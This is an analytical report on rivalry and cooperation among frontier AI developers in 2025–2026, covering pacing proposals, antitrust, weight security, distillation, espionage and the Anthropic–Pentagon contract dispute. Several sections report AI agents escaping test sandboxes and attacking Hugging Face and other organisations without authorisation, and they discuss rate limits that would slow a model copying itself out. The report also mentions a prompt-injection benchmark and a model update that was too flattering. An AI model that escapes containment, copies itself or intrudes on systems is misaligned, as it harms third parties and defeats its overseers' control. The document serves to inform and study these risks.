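Developers already use results from Gray Swan in their marketing. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said the model was harder to trick with hidden malicious instructions than any other frontier model, citing a test that Gray Swan had developed and run. OpenAI could now advertise its 0.8% in the same way. Public scores give the leaders a reason to talk about safety, and the companies at the bottom a reason to fix their models or criticize the test. A company could also improve its score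 by training its models on scenarios like Gray Swan's, without making the models more honest elsewhere.

### From sharing tests to slowing down

In 2026 the companies began to discuss the pace of development. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman told employees OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other developers, after warnings from researchers, including some of its own.

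On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

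He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers could now learn a great deal from current models, and he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
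- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman quickly said that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). This is a fairly clear case of one company's promise drawing a similar promise from a rival, which is how Amodei says competition on safety should work. This kind of commitment can also help firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

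A few days later, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The companies had therefore been talking before Amodei's essay appeared. They have not published any agreement to pause or schedule for slowing down together. OpenAI's pauses in August and September and Anthropic's delay in November may each have been a separate decision.

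In his November follow-up, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He still wanted a slower pace, and proposed a law that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. A law would also bind reluctant companies, and it would avoid the risk that a voluntary deal is illegal.

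### The antitrust question

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Its usual targets include competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A court could view an agreement to hold back better models in much the same way, even if all the companies sincerely feared a disaster.

Safety is a limited defence for agreements that restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a professional rule that stopped them from competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that blamed competition for unsafe models would have to explain why their case was different, for example by showing that a shared standard made the product better and was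 no stricter than necessary.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the lawsuit names as SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance, and cite Lehane's remark as confirmation. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

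The plaintiffs have a difficult case, because companies may lawfully act alike if they have not agreed to do so. Endorsing a rival's idea falls short of agreeing to terms, and no internal documents support the claim. Even so, the lawsuit gives executives a reason to say less in public about cooperation. Lehane's comments told the public more about the talks but also gave the plaintiffs more evidence.

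Officials have so far been unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

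Some people think the companies don't need an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC set a partial precedent in 2014, when they said that companies could share information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk if they did it properly. Sharing jailbreaks is much closer to this than agreeing on release dates is.

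However, there has been no general guidance since the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update, but they do not appear to have issued one by early December. In November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance. Until the agencies issue new guidance, a cautious lawyer can advise against almost any conversation about pace, and a company that never wanted to slow down can use that advice as an excuse.

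### Promises in Washington and Paris

Companies can make the same promises to a government instead of to one another. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says it also supports something like his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

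The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, and so did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

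The alerts could be useful if companies send them promptly. But Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, so developers that did cannot count on hearing from them through it. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each signer decide when outsiders may test its models. Google and Meta did sign the American accord. Their absence from the Paris Call does not by itself show whether they cared more about favour in Washington or objected to something in the text.

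### When rivals cooperate

Frontier developers have cooperated most readily when they had to give up little. The 2025 tests covered models already on sale, and the joint papers dealt with general theory. But this does not seem to be enough, since the 2026 agreement also excluded unreleased models and was still abandoned after lawyers became involved.

Mutual benefit helps explain why companies share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. A warning about a jailbreak protects competitors without obviously weakening the company that sends it. Agreeing to slow down is harder because a company that keeps its promise loses ground to one that breaks it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies find the idea attractive because they would keep that advantage, which is also why it looks suspicious to antitrust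 officials.

Public pressure probably mattered too. The talks became public after the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from OpenAI's staff, and the American accord came two weeks later at a White House event. But progress in AI had also sped up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which has led to a separate dispute over its motives. All this happened within a few months, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which influence was strongest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and therefore does not want the companies to regulate themselves.

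Joint tests cover only what both sides agree to expose. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and the proposed 2026 agreement would not have given Anthropic access to such models. A careless company can also refuse to take part, so joint tests may miss the developers that most need a rival's scrutiny.

Even a limited test has some value, because the company that agrees to it does not choose the questions. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had tried scenarios in specialised areas, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, that went beyond the tests OpenAI usually prioritised. A rival also has the expertise to find faults and little reason to overlook them. These points answer the objection reasonably well for released models. Evaluators embedded in a company can see far more of a model still in training than a competitor could, but METR's experience at Anthropic shows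 that the company may still decide how much of the evidence others see.

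## Security against rivals

Rivalry gives a frontier AI developer a reason to protect its model weights, research methods and model outputs, because competitors could profit from them. But it also rewards speed, so the company may be reluctant to spend weeks testing a new model or strengthening the sandbox that contains it.

Theft and containment failures also harm different parties. If a competitor copied Claude's weights, Anthropic would lose much of the value of its training. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI got bad publicity, but Hugging Face suffered the intrusion. A developer that considered only its own profits would therefore spend more readily on preventing theft than on containment.

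Some safeguards against the theft of model weights would also slow a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than eleven days, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit would do little to stop an agent from attacking other computers, which requires far less data.

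### How well the companies protect model weights

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, RAND estimated which attackers could carry out each type of attack, then described defences that would roughly achieve each of five security levels (SL).

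| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Attackers' budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those states | $1 billion |

RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 without government help. Reaching it takes years of planning, partly because it can require new buildings and different hardware. A company that waited until its models were dangerous enough to need SL5 would be too late, but one that started early would spend money on security that its competitors could spend on chips.

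All the safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) promise stronger protection for weights as models become more dangerous. Companies are vaguer about what they have already achieved:

| Company | Date | What it has said |
|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2025 | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on the danger, but as a goal for the industry |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Put its ASL-3 standard into effect, aimed mainly at attackers without a state behind them |
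| OpenAI | July 2025 | First treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High for biological risk, which calls for stronger security under its framework |
| xAI | August 2025 | Said its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information |

None of the four appears to have said publicly which RAND level it has reached. Their own standards do not match RAND's levels exactly. For instance, RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders.

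Outsiders have made rough estimates of frontier developers' security. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker put most developers between SL2 and SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and said that none of this was public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of a leading model.

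Companies have a good reason to be vague about their security, since details of their defences would help attackers. This weakens unravelling, because customers cannot assume that a silent company has poor security.

### The dispute over distillation

A competitor can learn from a model without stealing its weights by training its own model on the model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors distill their models without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

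In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. OpenAI made its accusation in a letter to the US House of Representatives committee on competition with China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

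The US government soon took up the complaint. In April a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander". PC Gamer guessed that Anthropic had helped bring the issue to the White House's attention, because Anthropic and the White House were in talks that month. The timing fits, but OpenAI had also lobbied Congress on the subject. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which can cut foreign companies off from American technology.

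On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also listed the American models each company had targeted. The Associated Press (2026) identifies these as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and says the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China rejected the accusations the next day. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

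The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese AI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, but China rejects that account.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion, nearly 500 times as many. However, developers use much less data in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, and good examples are especially valuable then, so a fairly small number of answers from Claude could have a large effect.

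Anthropic can count the exchanges but cannot see what a Chinese company did with them. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers. Both sides also have a stake in the result. American companies look stronger and have a better case for government protection if their competitors depend on them, while Chinese companies want credit for their own research. White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

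### What companies hide, and what it costs researchers

Distillation gives developers a reason to show customers less. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's written reasoning instead of the full text, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Google and Anthropic also moved to summaries in 2025. Summaries reveal less to competitors, but also to researchers checking whether a model's reasoning mentions taking a shortcut or being in a test.

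Companies have also made it harder to get an account. OpenAI began asking some business customers for identity documents in 2025. Anthropic responded to the 2026 campaigns by tightening checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which it said fraudsters had often exploited. It also said it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. If it succeeds, outside researchers may not know whether they are studying the model's normal behaviour or the effect of a defence against copying.

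Safety testing can look like distillation because both involve sending a model many similar questions. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. That is more than four times the average for the accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. A tester who loses an account halfway through may never find the fault. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith.

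Competition for customers limits how strict these restrictions can be. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April that companies had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use (Toner (2026)). Strict identity checks would send some legitimate customers to rivals. Just Security argues that the companies' technical defences will not deter Chinese laboratories, so the government should act. The companies do help one another with these defences, and Anthropic said it was sharing signs of distillation with other developers.

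### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. It told the FBI, which arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. The public learned of the arrest four days later. The criminal complaint did not name the company, but OpenAI confirmed that it was the one, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

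OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. These are the assets that customers and officials worry about most, but the statement does not settle whether the device had recorded anything. A recorded conversation between executives could reveal research plans or release dates even if no one had accessed the company's computers.

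The engineer, a Saudi national who had worked on OpenAI's products since July 2025, pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026) reports. The charge carries up to five years in prison. A judge had refused bail in October after prosecutors said the engineer seemed to have considerable support from a foreign government. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that prosecutors pointed to plane tickets that a Saudi military official had booked for the engineer's wife and son.

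The defence says the official is a relative by marriage, and that the family had planned a parental-leave trip more than two weeks before the alleged offence. The complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings, and prosecutors do not appear to have linked the device to another AI company. In a 2024 case that involved competitors more directly, the Justice Department alleged that a former Google engineer had shared AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies.

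OpenAI was less forthcoming about an earlier breach. In 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details about its technology. The New York Times reported a year later that OpenAI had told its staff and board about the breach but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer information. The 2026 case may show that OpenAI has become more open, but the arrest would have made that case hard to keep quiet.

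### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) founded the security start-up Cathedral in 2026. In October, the company said its AI agents had found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them.

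Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the agents got in through third-party business software and reached systems for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said the agents had seen salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. According to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of these systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the systems did hold business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records.

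They disagree about what the test proved and whether Cathedral followed the rules:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| Importance | A warning about how the US protects its most sensitive technology | Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security |
| Conduct | Kept its access to data to a minimum | Cathedral broke some rules and did not report everything it had done |

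Both statements about time could be true if Cathedral counted only its successful attempt. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The word "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest or flagged it only later.

The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though this is hard for every company. Anthropic had a similar problem in April, when unauthorised users reached its restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

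Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, so a dramatic result is good advertising. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an equally strong reason to play the result down. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors had valued the months-old start-up at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were paying for its services. Musk once led DOGE and owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, but there is no public evidence that he or xAI had any part in the test.

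Anthropic said it had told federal officials about the intrusion. The public heard about it from the Washington Post, which had obtained Cathedral's draft. Anthropic might have published its own account later, but an outsider with a commercial interest forced the disclosure.

### A mathematician's drafts in OpenAI's coding tool

Researchers sometimes give a company information about a rival's work by using the company's products. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, spent nearly a year working on the equations of fluid flow with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They called it a personal collaboration and used both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. They made a breakthrough on related equations on 15 August 2026.

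OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. It then set its agents to work on all the open ones, and they solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, after about 88 hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both OpenAI and Buckmaster, who asked the company whether its model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but Buckmaster says the company did not answer a second question about training.

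OpenAI later denied having seen the pair's unpublished work. The pair's general approach came from published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so a similar proof is weak evidence that OpenAI used the drafts. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether it did.

According to Willison, OpenAI was willing to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

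The dispute gives researchers a reason to keep valuable work out of a competitor's tools, whatever happened to the drafts. A developer can promise not to train on their data, but researchers have to trust it to keep that promise.

### Why containment is harder to observe

Companies announce many of their measures against rivals because they have to tell customers about identity checks and banned uses, and because accusing a rival of distillation may win government support. But outsiders usually learn how well a sandbox works only when a model gets out of it. A long list of announced security measures is therefore poor evidence that competition has made a company safer overall.

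A developer may not know that its containment has failed, so its silence does not show that containment is working. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In this case a rival's disclosure improved security because it gave Anthropic a specific failure to look for.

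These incidents do not show that competition caused the weak containment. Engineers can build a faulty sandbox without pressure to hurry, and more capable models are harder to contain. Better evidence would be an internal record of managers refusing a safety team's request for more time because a competitor was about to launch. No company appears to have published such a record about the 2026 escapes.

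## Public criticism between companies and the contest for customers

Frontier developers often criticise each other's safety practices, motives and products in public. A rival's staff could be useful critics because they understand the technology and gain by exposing a competitor's faults, but they also gain by exaggerating them. The public record of four disputes between July 2025 and spring 2026 is good enough to check whether the critic was right, whether the other company changed anything, and whether the critic met its own standard.

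### Safety practice: the release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish such cards, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He also thought Grok's new "companion mode" would worsen people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless", Fortune (2025) reported. Marks admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested their models and wrote up the results.

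Barak and Marks were right that xAI had published nothing about its safety tests. But Marks went too far in suggesting that xAI had done none. An outsider could not know that, and an adviser to xAI denied it.

xAI first responded to a more visible problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk had said. On 15 July xAI announced that it had changed the model's instructions and published the details, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The system card followed on 20 August. In it, xAI reported that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and described filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. xAI also published cards for its next two major releases that autumn.

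The criticism may have helped persuade xAI to publish, but the company had other reasons too. It had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice at the end of July, days before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, and journalists were also asking about the missing card.

OpenAI had not always met the standard Barak set. It had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, and later that month it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. But both researchers were speaking for themselves, and neither lapse makes the criticism of xAI less accurate.

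### Motive: Altman on the Mythos warning

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, saying that criminals could use it to attack software. Later that month Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, according to *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic’s cyber model, Mythos*. He compared Anthropic to a company that announces it has built a bomb and then sells bomb shelters.

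Anthropic's warning about Mythos was probably both accurate and good advertising. Outsiders can check whether the danger was real, though not Anthropic's motives. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the government, cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos that April. President Trump had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products only weeks earlier, so these agencies had little reason to help its marketing.

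OpenAI also restricted its own models for similar reasons. A week before the podcast, it had released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security workers whose identity it had checked, and it restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber soon afterwards. It first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

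OpenAI planned to give thousands of defenders access through its programme, while Anthropic started with a few dozen organisations. Wider access lets more people repair their software but also makes misuse more likely. Altman could have criticised Anthropic's choice on those grounds without questioning whether its warning was sincere.

### Product: Anthropic's advertisements about advertising

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, place them below the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. On 4 February Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. It also released commercials with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother. An actor playing a chatbot gives ordinary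 advice, then recommends a dating site for meeting older women. Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February.

Altman replied that the commercials had made him laugh but were "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run advertisements that way. He added that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wanted to serve the billions who could not pay for a subscription.

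The commercials misrepresented OpenAI's plan, as Altman said, because the plan kept advertisements separate from answers. Anthropic was right that advertising was coming to chatbots, and OpenAI began its test on 9 February, the day after the game. In 2024, Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. Anthropic could make its promise more easily because it earns most of its money from businesses. It also reserved the right to change its mind, provided that it explained why.

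### What the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept

The most serious dispute was over military contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than those for its other customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

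In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on killing without human control and on surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that the law on surveillance was written before AI made it possible to analyse so much data about Americans, so a lawful use could still be an abuse.

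The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception. Depending on such a call during an operation would be risky, even if Anthropic always said yes.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was treating the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Hegseth also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Competition strengthened the government's position,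 because the government could replace a company that insisted on limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

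### OpenAI's contract

According to Fortune (2026), Altman had told his staff on 26 February that OpenAI would seek the same two limits as Anthropic. The following evening, hours after the ban, he announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

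| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Specified uses prohibited, even if lawful | All lawful purposes allowed |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
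| Technical enforcement | Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude or block a use | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its engineers take part |

Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to more than 2,000 employees, which The Information published on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he called the deal "80% safety theater". He also called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said "straight up lies". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had accepted the terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees".

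Altman was more generous in public, telling CNBC on 27 February that he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it cared about safety. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation, and asked for all developers to get the same terms. But it also wrote, in what was clearly a criticism of Anthropic, that other laboratories had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

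Both companies had found a real weakness in the other's terms. As OpenAI pointed out, Anthropic relied on a contractual promise it had no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI's original wording was weak, as Amodei said, because it permitted some monitoring of Americans and did not mention data that the government might buy from commercial brokers. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best".

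OpenAI also argued that a model running only in the cloud could not power autonomous weapons, but a weapon with a data link could take instructions from such a model. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had offered no proof of its claims. OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders could not check whether other parts weakened the published terms.

OpenAI added the stronger language on surveillance within three days. It also said the Pentagon had agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Altman conceded that the original deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", in a post quoted by FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*. The revised agreement was reportedly still unsigned on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to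 address surveillance concerns* (2026).

Amodei's memo probably did not cause the revision, because The Information published it two days afterwards. Users, employees and journalists had been criticising the deal all weekend. Anthropic's earlier public refusal mattered because it gave them something to compare OpenAI's contract with. OpenAI answered Anthropic's arguments point by point when it announced the deal.

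Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei apologised for the memo, whose tone even people sympathetic to Anthropic had criticised. Weak contract wording did not establish that Altman had lied, which would have required evidence that he knew his statements were false. Anthropic kept the two limits at considerable risk to its business, but on the day of the meeting with Hegseth it dropped the promise in its safety policy to pause development regardless of what its rivals did.

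### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had sent Anthropic two letters under two different laws, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about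 a possible contract.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin accepted it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

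The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently under the second law, voting 2–1 on 25 September to let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk to national security, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

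The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Together, they leave Claude excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain but reject the much broader ban on Anthropic's business. Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government was expected to appeal in California, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree.

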